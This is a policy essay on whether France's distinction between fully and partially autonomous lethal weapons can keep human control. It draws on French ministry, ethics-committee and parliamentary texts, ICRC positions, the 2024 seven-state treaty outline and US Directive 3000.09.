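# Fully and partially autonomous weapons: is the distinction coherent as a way to keep human control?

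## What does it mean for a weapon to be autonomous, and what would make the distinction coherent?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Navies have had such weapons for more than forty years, mostly guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and some armed forces now have others that fly out and search for targets. France and some other states hold that governments can keep people in control of the use of force by forbidding "fully" autonomous lethal weapons while allowing "partially" autonomous ones. France defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that could change its own rules or mission and kill outside human control. A partially autonomous weapon, in its usage, may do everything up to and including the strike, provided it stays within limits that commanders have set. Whether this position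 is coherent depends on how it separates the two categories and on how much control people actually have over the weapons it permits.

States have argued about this mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems, without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (Digital Watch, *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*).

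### The basic vocabulary

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) define a weapon system to include the munition, the platform that launches it, the sensors, the targeting process and the communication links. These parts may be on different vehicles, so an ordinary missile can belong to an autonomous weapon system if a computer elsewhere in the system picks its targets.

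The critical functions are the steps that lead to the use of force: identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Autonomy in other functions does not make a weapon autonomous. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, excludes systems that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that someone has already chosen. Scharre and Horowitz go further and say that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. A landmine and a toaster both run unsupervised on a simple switch, and the landmine is more dangerous entirely because of its task.

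Activation is the point after which a weapon needs no more human intervention to select and engage targets. For some weapons this is the launch, and for others it is when an operator switches on an automatic mode. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats activation as the start of the attack because it is the last moment at which a person is certain to have a say, though it notes that lawyers disagree. Much can change between activation and strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the weapon hits it.

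The weapon strikes when its sensor data match a target profile, which is a pattern such as a radar emission, a heat signature, or the shape and speed of a type of vehicle. *Target profiles* (2020), by the disarmament organisation Article 36, proposed building the definition of these weapons around this concept. The matching can be very simple. The target-recognition software surveyed in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), checked whether a signature fitted a template in a stored library, and could not learn new signatures after deployment. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts even mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

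The profile also separates an autonomous weapon from a rifle or a guided bomb. The user of an autonomous weapon approves a category of target, an area and a period, but does not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

### In, on and out of the loop

In 2012 Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, introduced three terms that many writers still use. A weapon with a person "in" the loop applies force only on a human command. A weapon with a person "on" the loop selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with people "out of" the loop selects targets and fires without any human input or interaction.

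An article on the website Just Security draws the usual inference that each step from "in" to "on" to "out of" the loop gives the machine more freedom and people less direct control. This is a fair description of who has the authority to stop what. But the terms describe an operator's position, and an operator can have the authority to intervene while understanding very little.

The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988 is the standard case of a failure in which people were in the loop throughout and had accurate information from their equipment. The Aegis combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes detected the airliner and showed the crew that it was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers were under stress and already believed that they faced a combat aircraft descending to attack, so they misread the information and decided to fire.

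Supervision may come too late to prevent a wrong engagement. Scharre and Horowitz point out that defensive guns and missiles react so fast that their operators may only be able to stop the system from going on to another. An operator can also lose the power to intervene and still know exactly what they are attacking. A pilot who fires a homing missile at a particular aircraft may be unable to call it back, yet Scharre and Horowitz count the pilot as in the loop because a person chose the target. Their companion paper, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), makes control depend on informed decisions, sufficient information about target, weapon and context, and proper testing and training, none of which is guaranteed by having an operator in the loop.

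### Three rules of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, has three rules that bear on every attack.

The principle of distinction requires parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Suppose a commander uses an autonomous weapon to destroy the utility trucks that enemy soldiers are using. Fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape, which would also fit the weapon's target profile. The ICRC therefore wants states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

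Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An air force might launch loitering munitions at enemy radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defence system. In the ICRC's reading, the commander may consider the whole assault when judging the military advantage of each strike. Civilian harm is harder to estimate because it depends on where each radar is and who is near it when the munition strikes, and the commander may know neither at launch.

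The rule on precautions in attack requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm looks excessive. The ICRC argues that this rule may oblige a commander to choose a slower weapon over one that fires too fast for anyone to intervene, if the slower weapon could feasibly do the job and would let a person stop the strike.

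The ICRC holds that all three rules are addressed to people. A machine can measure and match, but a person has to judge whether the attack is lawful and remains answerable for that judgement. With an autonomous weapon, that person has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.

### Four specimen systems

The remotely piloted armed drone is the clearest case. A crew on the ground flies the aircraft over a data link and watches video from its cameras. The crew finds a possible target, identifies it, gets any permission the rules of engagement require, and releases a weapon. If the weapon is a laser-guided bomb, someone keeps a laser on the target and the bomb steers towards the spot. The aircraft may follow a route or land by itself, but in the type of drone that Scharre and Horowitz describe, a person controls every use of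 a weapon, so all the critical functions stay with people.

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, as a last defence against missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. Its radar detects an object, and the control system works out whether the object is coming closer, whether its predicted path leads to the ship, and how fast it is moving. The object counts as a target only if it is heading for the ship at a speed within limits that the crew can adjust. If there are several targets, guns of this type generally fire at the most imminent threat first. Phalanx then fires, checks whether it has destroyed the target, and continues. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), it fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds of continuous fire.

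According to SIPRI, air-defence systems of this kind have two modes. In one, an operator must approve each engagement, and in the other, the system fires by itself while the operator watches and can abort. *Last line of defense*, by the manufacturer RTX, adds that the newer Block 1B version has control stations where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it. The same gun can therefore have a person in the loop or on the loop, depending on the mode.

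Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that is itself the warhead. Its crew launches it from a canister on land or on a ship. IAI advertises that they need no prior intelligence about the target's location. Harpy flies to a preset area and searches for emissions from air-defence radars. If an emission fits its criteria, it dives into the radar and explodes. Users can also program weapons of this family to move on to a secondary target when they cannot find the preferred one. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no target. SIPRI reported that the original Harpy has no mode in which a person approves the strike, while the later Harpy NG and Harop have modes with and without human approval.

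Harpy's autonomy comes mainly from how long it can fly and how widely it can search, and owes little to clever software. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless someone aims it at a particular radar. Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours and search a wide area, which is enough to move the choice of the specific target from the person to the weapon, even if the two seekers are about equally sophisticated.

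The last example, target-recommendation software, is a kind of decision-support system and applies no force itself. It compares images, radar returns or other data with known signatures or patterns, then marks and ranks the likely targets for an operator. The operator approves or rejects each one, and a separate weapon carries out any strike. Militaries have used such recognition software mainly for targets that are out of sight or too fast for a person to track. SIPRI found that it worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections rose considerably when the weather worsened or the scene became cluttered.

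The ICRC excludes this software from its definition of an autonomous weapon because a person still decides whether to use force. That limit is reasonable for a paper about weapons. But by the time the operator decides, the software has done most of the identifying and much of the selecting, and the operator chooses among the candidates it has picked out.

### Three tests of coherence

For the distinction between full and partial autonomy to do what its defenders want, it has to pass three tests:

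1. Does the definition put each weapon on one side, whoever applies it?
2. Does the forbidden side contain any real or foreseeable weapon?
3. Do people have more control over weapons on the permitted side?

Whether Harpy counts as fully autonomous depends on the definition. The maker's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), describes it as "fully autonomous", and the loop terms give the same result for the original model. Other writers reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves in ways nobody could predict from their code, which would exclude Harpy because it follows pre-programmed rules. An official using the French definition would have to find out whether Harpy can change its own rules. Cook argues in *Taming Killer Robots* that much of the quarrel over these weapons comes from an often unstated disagreement about what "fully autonomous" means. A government may define its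 terms as it likes, but its definition fails if two competent officials with the same text and the same facts about a weapon reach different answers. Phalanx can also be classified differently depending on whether a definition goes by what the weapon is capable of or by the mode in use.

A ban can matter before the weapons it forbids exist, but only if some military could build them and might want them. The ICRC counts the bans on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers in 1995 among the most successful in history because states agreed on them before anyone had fielded the weapons. Scharre and Horowitz argued in 2015 that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons would almost certainly miss what was new and worrying about autonomy, which is a reason to set the threshold above the autonomy of present weapons. But if the threshold is so high that no commander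 would ever accept a weapon that met it, governments could agree to the ban without giving up anything or changing how their forces fight.

The test of control matters most, and a definition can fail it while passing the other two. A ban on autonomous weapons heavier than one tonne would sort every weapon without dispute and might well forbid some real ones, but weight has no particular connection with control. People disagree about what control consists of. On a modest reading, people control a weapon if they can foresee what it will strike and can stop it from striking anything else. By that standard, a Phalanx in automatic mode on an empty sea may be under better control than a strike that a hurried operator approves from a list, even though a person approves each target only in the second case. The type of target, the size of the area, the length of the mission and the presence of civilians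 all affect how much control people have, and each can vary while the weapon's degree of autonomy stays the same.

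## Where does France draw the line, and why?

France draws the line at a weapon's ability to leave the limits that commanders have set for it. Ministers, diplomats, members of parliament and an ethics committee developed this position between 2019 and 2024. They did not always define the line in the same way, and some weapons fall on different sides of it depending on the definition used.

### The refusal of 2019

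Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, made the best-known statement of this refusal in a speech at Saclay, near Paris, on 5 April 2019. Parly (2019), in *Intelligence artificielle et défense*, described lethal autonomous weapon systems as weapons that could act without any human supervision, change the framework of their mission and assign themselves new missions. Parly said that no such weapon existed in any theatre of operations and that France would not deploy one. Doing so, Parly argued, would go against French principles and have no operational interest for a state whose forces respect international law. Parly spent most of the speech, though, arguing for military AI, and promised it 100 million euros a year from 2019 to 2025.

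Eight months later, Parly (2019) stated the refusal in English in *How AI figures into operational superiority*. France would not let a machine decide who lives and who dies if it were to "act fully autonomously and escape any form of human control". Read strictly, this refuses only machines that meet both conditions. A machine that decides by itself whom to kill, within limits set by a commander, might meet only the first. Parly required all other weapons to stay subordinate to human command. People would define and validate their rules of operation, use and engagement, and would keep sufficient control over the weapons in the field, but Parly did not promise that a person would approve each strike.

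French diplomats took the same position under the CCW in August 2019. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) reproduces it. They wanted states to reserve the term LAWS for fully autonomous systems, and not to confuse these with remotely operated weapons, automated weapons, or weapons that use AI to support a human decision. They defined a fully autonomous system as one that could set or alter the framework of its mission without human validation and use lethal force without any human control or oversight.

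At that stage France was wary of the phrase "human control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, noted that the French delegation rejected the term at those same August talks and contrasted this with what the minister had said in the spring. By 2021, however, French diplomats were asking for "sufficient human control" in their working papers.

### A broader definition in parliament

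The National Assembly's defence committee assigned two of its members to study the question. They spent almost seven months on it and held about thirty hearings, where witnesses disagreed about whether lethal autonomous weapons existed. Some said they already did, others that they did not and could not, and others that they did not yet but might in the medium term. In their July 2020 report, *Rapport d’information sur les systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes* (de Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020), the two members agreed with the last group.

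They treated autonomy as a continuum. Drawing on the word's Greek roots, "self" and "rule", they took full autonomy, at the far end, to be a system's ability to set its own mission, which is close to Parly's account. But they adopted a wider definition that covers weapon systems able to choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. A weapon can meet this definition without changing its mission or its rules. Harpy, which flies to a preset area and picks out a radar to attack, seems to fit.

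The definition's scope depends on the words "changing environment". Pelliard, in *Ethique et systèmes d’armes autonomes*, published by the French strategic studies institute FMES, reads them narrowly. On his reading, the definition covers a weapon only if it analyses its surroundings to determine for itself whether the conditions for using force are met. A weapon that selects its target by sound or heat is still excluded if people have fixed its rules of engagement exactly. Pelliard adds that the deputies could say in 2020 that no weapon meeting the definition existed, but that this is hard to assert now.

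The deputies' policy advice rests on the narrower idea. They wrote that *fully* autonomous weapons do not interest the armed forces because no army wants "Rambo or Terminator". They preferred effective regulation to a preventive ban, which they thought futile against weapons that did not exist. They also worried that the quarrel over killer robots would hold back French military AI, and recalled how far France had fallen behind with drones. These arguments work for a machine that assigns itself missions, but they are much weaker for one that only chooses and engages its own target, because armies have bought weapons like that.

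### The two definitions of 2021

At Saclay, Parly had also announced a standing ethics committee for the ministry. It began work in January 2020 with eighteen members, including generals, engineers, a historian and a neurologist. The minister immediately asked it about autonomy in lethal weapons, and the opinion it delivered on 29 April 2021 is still the fullest statement of the French distinction. In French, the two classes are SALA (lethal autonomous weapon systems) and SALIA (lethal weapon systems "integrating autonomy"). The English version uses LAWS for the first and PALWS, for partially autonomous lethal weapon systems, for the second.

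The Committee's definition of the forbidden class, LAWS, has four parts:

1. It is a lethal weapon system that people have programmed to be capable of changing its own rules of operation.
2. Those rules include, in particular, the ones on engaging targets.
3. The change goes beyond a determined framework of use.
4. The system can compute decisions to act "without any assessment of the situation by human military command".

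The first part concerns what a weapon can do, so a system belongs to the class even if nobody ever uses the ability. A weapon that malfunctions does not belong to it, because someone must have programmed the ability in. The Committee stressed that autonomy depends on automation, which depends on software, and that people write the software's rules, including any rule that lets the system disregard the others. It noted that some experts therefore regard a machine that modifies its own programming as a contradiction in terms.

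The fourth part uses "assessment of the situation" in a military sense, to mean the reasoning by which a commander considers everything relevant to the situation and decides what to do. A weapon in the forbidden class can act where no commander has done this reasoning.

The definition of the permitted class, PALWS, has five parts:

1. It is a lethal weapon system that integrates automation and software.
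2. Commanders can assign it the computation and execution of tasks in critical functions "such as identification, classification, interception and engagement".
3. They do so after assessing the situation, and under their own responsibility.
4. The assignment has limits of time and space, and conditions.
5. The system has technical safeguards or intrinsic characteristics that prevent failures and misuse, and that stop commanders from giving up two duties, assessing the situation and reporting.

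The second part lists engagement among the tasks, so once a commander has assigned it, the weapon may strike without anyone approving the particular target. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to look for armoured vehicles in one valley for two hours. It can find one, classify it and dive at it, and still count as partially autonomous. If its software could move the search to the next valley without approval, it would belong to the forbidden class, but it would still be permitted if the move required an officer's approval, given by radio.

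The Committee accepts that a partially autonomous weapon may carry machine-learning software that can change the weapon's rules during a mission, or those of another partially autonomous weapon, provided that the chain of command prevails. The difference between the permitted weapon and the forbidden one is therefore whether such a change can take the weapon outside its framework. That framework can be wide or narrow, because the definition sets no limit on the area, the duration or the variety of targets.

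The French joint doctrine centre, whose definitions the Committee appended to its opinion, uses a scale of four steps: remotely operated, supervised, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. The centre's "semi-autonomous" system, which differs from the American category of the same name, carries out its tasks without human intervention under programming that only people can change. This is close to the Committee's permitted class. The centre's "fully autonomous" system is more extreme than the Committee's LAWS because it is not subordinate to the chain of command and nobody can control it or switch it off, whereas the Committee's four conditions do not rule out an off switch.

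According to a note beneath these definitions, the ICRC would call some weapons "autonomous" that the centre calls "semi-autonomous", and the difference matters for weapons already in service. A French official and an ICRC lawyer can therefore agree on everything a weapon does but disagree on whether it is autonomous.

### Where automation ends

The Committee also draws a lower boundary, between partially autonomous weapons and automated ones. Its examples of automated weapons are an underwater mine that detects a warship and the proximity fuze of an air-to-air missile. Each has one main sensor that detects an object and one main reaction that destroys it. Neither has what roboticists call decision-making autonomy, the ability to compute and then perform non-trivial actions in a changing environment. The Committee also places low-level functions, such as camouflage or holding altitude, below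 this boundary, and it excludes decision-support software from the classification.

Jeangène Vilmer (2021), who was a member of the Committee and directed the ministry's institute for strategic research, gives a simpler test in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*. An automated system always reacts to the same stimulus in the same way, while an autonomous one can learn and adjust. Jeangène Vilmer names several existing weapons that could count as partially autonomous, including the Israeli loitering munition Harop, the Turkish Kargu-2 drone and the uncrewed American warship Sea Hunter.

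By this test, "some air defense systems" are automated, like mines. The Committee, however, uses Phalanx, the ship's gun, to show how hard it can be to establish responsibility after an incident with a partially autonomous weapon. It does not classify Phalanx, but the example would not fit if the gun were only automated. France permits both automated and partially autonomous weapons, so the disagreement does not affect the ban, but it does affect which weapons need the safeguards the Committee wants for partial autonomy.

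### Why France renounces one kind

The Committee gave four reasons for renouncing fully autonomous weapons, and extended the refusal from using them to making and exporting them.

The first reason is that fully autonomous weapons would break the chain of command. French military law makes commanders fully responsible for the orders they give and subordinates responsible for carrying them out, but nobody would have ordered a new mission that a weapon set for itself.

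The second reason is constitutional. Under Articles 5, 15, 20 and 21 of the French constitution, the president and the government must be free to decide how to use the armed forces, and military leaders answer to them for every engagement. A weapon that could change its own mission would take part of that decision away from the president and the government. This reason would apply even if the weapon never mistook a civilian for a soldier, but the constitution binds only France.

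The third reason is international humanitarian law. The Committee saw no assurance that a fully autonomous weapon would comply with it, and gave the example of a soldier threatened with a weapon by someone who has an adult's build and a child's features. Soldiers do not always resolve this situation the same way. They rely on the context, the rules of engagement and faint signals from their surroundings, and the Committee considered programming any of these a technological challenge.

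The last reason is military ethics, meaning honour, dignity, the controlled use of force, and humanity. The Committee feared that giving a machine the task of opening fire could cause an identity crisis in the armed forces or destroy their cohesion, and that the public might withdraw its support.

The first two reasons fit the French line exactly, since both concern obedience, and a weapon that cannot leave its framework obeys. The third fits less well, because a partially autonomous weapon could meet the same armed adolescent and would be no better at judging what to do. France could reply that a commander can choose a framework in which the case is unlikely to arise, such as the open sea, and that this only helps if the weapon stays there. This is a good reply, but it makes compliance with the law depend on how commanders define the framework.

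The fourth reason supports the line least, because partially autonomous weapons also open fire without a person's approval. The Committee held that using them is not in itself contrary to military honour or soldiers' dignity, but it conceded that French soldiers might object on ethical grounds. It also asked whether targeting and opening fire are special functions that a machine perhaps should not have, and left the answer to a risk analysis for each weapon.

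### What France wants from the other kind

The Committee grouped the benefits of partial autonomy under five words: performance, pertinence, precision, protection and permanence. Much of its case is about speed and numbers. Missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound leave defenders little time to react, and a swarm of small armed drones can present more targets than people can handle. Machines can also keep watch over an area as large as the Sahel, guard a base without a break, or clear a route of improvised bombs. The Committee expected autonomy to help forces penetrate strong air defences and handle large amounts of sensor data. It suggested that strikes could become more precise, because software can weigh more factors and does not get tired or frightened, but it cited no trials.

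The Committee also warned of several risks. Software that learns during a mission may behave in ways nobody wanted. Attackers may hack a system and take control of it. Operators may come to trust the machine blindly, and leaders may use such weapons too readily because their own soldiers are not in danger. The Committee therefore made its approval conditional on five guarantees, which it called command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence. They require a clear chain of responsibility, technical and operational validation, legal review throughout the weapon's life, training at every rank, and formal qualification of the critical functions.

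### Why proper use is not enough

A line that depends on a framework has a weakness, because an army could buy a weapon able to operate outside its framework and promise never to let it. The Committee addresses this in its fifth principle, P5. There it says that the two classes differ in their nature, meaning the human involvement in certain critical functions, and that the distinction cannot rest solely on people using the weapon properly. It must also rest on technical and organisational safeguards, such as built-in devices, certification, or design features that prevent misuse and stop people from giving up their role.

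The Committee's reason was that it could not rule out exceptional cases in which overriding the specifications would bring an operational advantage, so that commanders might find it acceptable. Parly had said that fully autonomous weapons were of no operational interest to a law-abiding state. The Committee evidently thought that the temptation could still arise, and wanted a stronger safeguard than a commander's restraint.

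How firm the line is depends on whether a weapon must have both technical and organisational safeguards or only one kind. P5 refers to technical *and* organisational safeguards, but the paragraph leading up to it refers to technical *or* organisational ones. A software lock is part of the weapon, whereas a rule that two officers must confirm an order belongs to the army that owns it. If organisational safeguards alone were enough, the same machine could be partially autonomous in one country and fully autonomous in another.

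Several of the Committee's 25 guidelines turn the principle into rules for operations:

- **G5.** Commanders systematically evaluate the consequences of lethal actions. Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel the mission.
- **G6.** For each mission, commanders set a framework with the target, the limits of space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement. The weapon never operates without one and never has the capacity to depart from it unless the chain of command intervenes.
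- **G7.** In an urgent situation the chain of command must receive an alert and must explicitly validate any new framework.
- **G8.** One partially autonomous weapon may not give another a mission that departs from the initial framework, unless the chain of command has validated it first.
- **G9.** Someone must clearly specify the conditions under which a weapon may go on learning during a mission in order to compute new tasks.
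- **G17.** There must be mechanisms that keep the weapon under human control, including emergency deactivation if necessary.

G6 is the core of the scheme, and it is strict because it forbids the ability to depart from the framework as well as actual departures. G9 is much looser. It calls for conditions on learning during a mission but does not specify them, although the Committee suggested in passing that machine learning should stay off-line so that people keep control over the data and over changes to the system. Jeangène Vilmer summarizes G9 more firmly than it is written, as a rule that nothing a weapon learns during a mission should be used to program new tasks without human involvement.

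For G17, the Committee listed several optional mechanisms. A weapon could stay in constant communication, report its position, accept an order to abort, or destroy itself if it loses contact. In the Committee's view, human control means supervising high-level goals, not directly monitoring the weapon's combat actions, though soldiers need enough information to follow the mission and take over when necessary. The doctrine centre allows a semi-autonomous system to go silent deliberately, for example for stealth. If the link breaks by accident, the system must keep strictly to the last framework it received, which may require it to return or go into stand-by.

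Pelliard names three means of control: framing the mission, justified trust that the system will stay within that frame, and a veto. He thinks a commander needs at least two of them, and calls the veto the best guarantee. But a veto needs a working communications link, which is unreliable under water or against jamming. Without one, control depends entirely on the frame and the testing behind it. These can keep a weapon where its commander sent it, but the commander cannot learn from them that a bus that was full of soldiers has gone back to carrying civilians.

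### The charge of banning what nobody wants

A few weeks after the opinion appeared, Jeangène Vilmer raised the objection that France defines lethal autonomous weapons so narrowly that it renounces something no army would want, and thereby makes realistic autonomous weapons seem acceptable. He called this a legitimate concern.

The reply is that people tend to assume a system is either fully autonomous or not autonomous at all. Jeangène Vilmer agrees that nobody wants a fully autonomous weapon in that sense, because a machine that set its own rules would be unpredictable and so militarily useless. Real weapons will gain autonomy by degrees, so a debate about full autonomy does not cover them, and some states have used the difficulty of defining it as an excuse for obstruction. Naming a middle category moves the discussion to these weapons without approving them, since each must first meet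 the Committee's conditions.

The defence also addresses responsibility for accidents. More layers of people are involved with an autonomous weapon, from the manufacturer to the commander, so it is harder to establish who is to blame. Jeangène Vilmer holds that this is still possible, and cites the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who argued in 2014 that autonomous decision-making does not break the causal chain. Investigators already face the same difficulty in assigning blame when an aircraft crashes on autopilot.

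This is a reasonable defence of having a middle category, but accepting it means giving up much of what Parly had claimed for the refusal. If nobody wants the forbidden class (a question with its own literature), renouncing it does little to keep people in control, and human control depends mainly on the conditions placed on the permitted class. Jeangène Vilmer seems content to rely on those conditions.

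The government quickly took up the Committee's definitions. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reported that the ministry first reacted by condemning any wish to develop, use or export weapons able to change their rules for lethal force beyond the framework initially set. In *Discours de Florence Parly, ministre des Armées, sur l'intelligence artificielle de défense*, given on 10 May 2021, Parly (2021) repeated the refusal she had made at Saclay and said the Committee's conclusions supported it. France's working paper for the GGE that year (France, 2021) built on the Committee's recommendations and added that humans would always "make critical decisions over the use of force".

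### One definition, two regimes

The meaning of LAWS changed in 2024. Responding to a UN request for states' views, France (2024) proposed a "two-tier" treaty as an additional protocol to the CCW. In a detailed outline annexed to the submission, Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway defined LAWS as systems that, once activated, can "identify, select, track, and apply force to targets, without further human intervention".

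That is the broad sense of the term, close to the ICRC's. Until then, France had used LAWS only for fully autonomous weapons, and the Committee had defined partially autonomous weapons by contrast with LAWS. The seven states now call both kinds LAWS and distinguish them by how the law would treat each.

| | Prohibited | Regulated |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it apart | Operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | Has decision-making autonomy in critical functions, within a specific framework |
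| What it can do | Set its own objectives, or change its programme or mission framework without human validation | Carry out identification, classification, interception and engagement that commanders assign |
| What states would have to do | Neither develop nor use it | Limit targets, duration, area and scale; test it; train its operators; keep human control |

The seven states left out remotely piloted weapons, automated systems, and weapons with autonomy only in low-level functions. So neither the ban nor the regulations would cover the kind of naval mine the Committee discusses, although the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

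The seven states also wanted to prohibit more than full autonomy. Their list includes autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause superfluous injury, and those whose effects nobody can limit, anticipate and control as the law requires in the circumstances of their use. A weapon could fall under this last ban even if it could not change any of its rules, for instance if it searched a crowded city for a target profile that civilians often match. These bans therefore cover weapons closer to those that exist. But only the ban on weapons outside human control is clearly new, because the states themselves noted that weapons incapable of complying with humanitarian law are already prohibited in effect.

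France's account of "sufficient human control" also became more specific. It requires people to make informed decisions about deploying and using a weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to use force lawfully. These requirements closely resemble the conditions that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2015. People must also be able to predict and explain how the weapon behaves, monitor its reliability during deployment, and approve any substantial change to the mission. France claimed that suitable policies can ensure all this for partially autonomous weapons, but that full autonomy makes it impossible.

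The foreign ministry gave the same account at home. In a written question, *Position de la France concernant les systèmes d'armes autonomes* (Le Gall, 2024), a left-wing deputy asked what France would do to obtain a treaty. The ministry answered in December 2024 that states should renounce weapons that operate outside any form of human control and should ensure that "partially autonomous" ones comply with humanitarian law. It wanted the protocol to be legally binding.

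### Restatements since 2025

The Committee returned to the subject in January 2025, in the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the French Armed Forces*. It did not change the 2021 definitions. It pointed out that military AI is a much broader field than autonomous weapons, and that an AI technology is not in itself a weapon that a treaty could ban. It added that commanders and operators must keep the right to depart from the system's recommendations, and that their superiors must treat doubts about its results as legitimate, even those based on intuition. A commander who has doubts should check whenever possible.

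The Committee also wanted commanders to be able to adjust the level of automation to the circumstances. In a saturation attack, or against an enemy's automated systems, people may be too slow, so the machine should be able to take over some tasks. This makes military sense and fits the idea of a framework that commanders set. It is harder to reconcile with P5, because the more a weapon's autonomy depends on a setting, the more control over the weapon depends on how people use it.

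French politicians have described the permitted class in stricter terms than the Committee did. In June 2026, Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)*, told the National Assembly's European affairs committee that weapons of this class are acceptable when the final decision to engage stays with a human. President Emmanuel Macron had said something similar in 2018, in remarks that Jeangène Vilmer quotes. He said that a human being has to give "the green light", because someone must take responsibility. Yet the 2021 definition lets commanders assign engagement, among other tasks, to the machine. The politicians' statements fit that definition only if the green light is the order to send the weapon out. If it is the approval of a particular strike, the permitted class excludes Harop when used without human approval, although Jeangène Vilmer would include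 it.

Pribetich was also the first of these French authors to criticize the criterion itself, which he considered too formal and possible to circumvent. He argued that once a treaty set a threshold, states would have an incentive to build weapons just below it and keep the ability to cross it quickly. He thought they would certainly cross it in a war. With reservations, he compared them to states that stay just short of the nuclear threshold. The committee then adopted the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de résolution européenne en faveur d’un traité juridiquement contraignant* (2026), which calls for a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations.

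P5 is France's answer to this worry, since a commander cannot simply choose to make a weapon fully autonomous if it has a built-in lock. But a software update could remove the lock, and other governments would have to trust that it exists. The seven-state outline does not provide for inspections. It encourages governments to exchange best practices voluntarily, including on their legal reviews of new weapons.

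## Do other governments mean the same thing by "fully autonomous"?

Governments do not agree on what "fully autonomous" means. France applies the phrase only to a weapon that could exceed the limits its commanders have set. The American rules do not contain the phrase, and mainly distinguish weapons by whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. British doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand what a commander wants, and China has proposed a definition that excludes any weapon that can be switched off. The ICRC uses the broad sense, which covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself.

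### The United States: review instead of a ban

American policy rests on Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but its design lets operators intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
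- A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon may search for possible targets, identify them, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator chooses the target. The operator can choose a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too general. Under this rule, the American missile HARM is semi-autonomous when someone fires it at a radar they have picked out, and Harpy is autonomous when its crew sends it to find any radar of the right kind, though France would permit both.

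The American directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by how their users intend to use them. It counts some homing missiles as semi-autonomous even though they lock on to a target only after launch, provided that the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. If a crew fired the same missile into an area where several vehicles might be, the missile would in effect pick one. The American distinction therefore depends partly on soldiers using the weapon properly. France's Defence Ethics Committee did not want its own distinction to depend on that alone.

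*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a case that the definitions leave open. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected. Tan also thinks the Pentagon should clarify whether a class as broad as "any armored vehicle" could count as a specific target group. That worry seems misplaced, because the directive explicitly excludes general classes and types. The scattered formation is a real gap, however, since two careful officers could classify the same drones differently even though the drones themselves had not changed.

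The directive allows autonomous weapons; a comment in the trade publication Breaking Defense when it came out said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". But three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three have to approve it again before the forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If the developers later make substantial changes to the algorithms, the targets or the intended environment, the weapon has to go through the process again.

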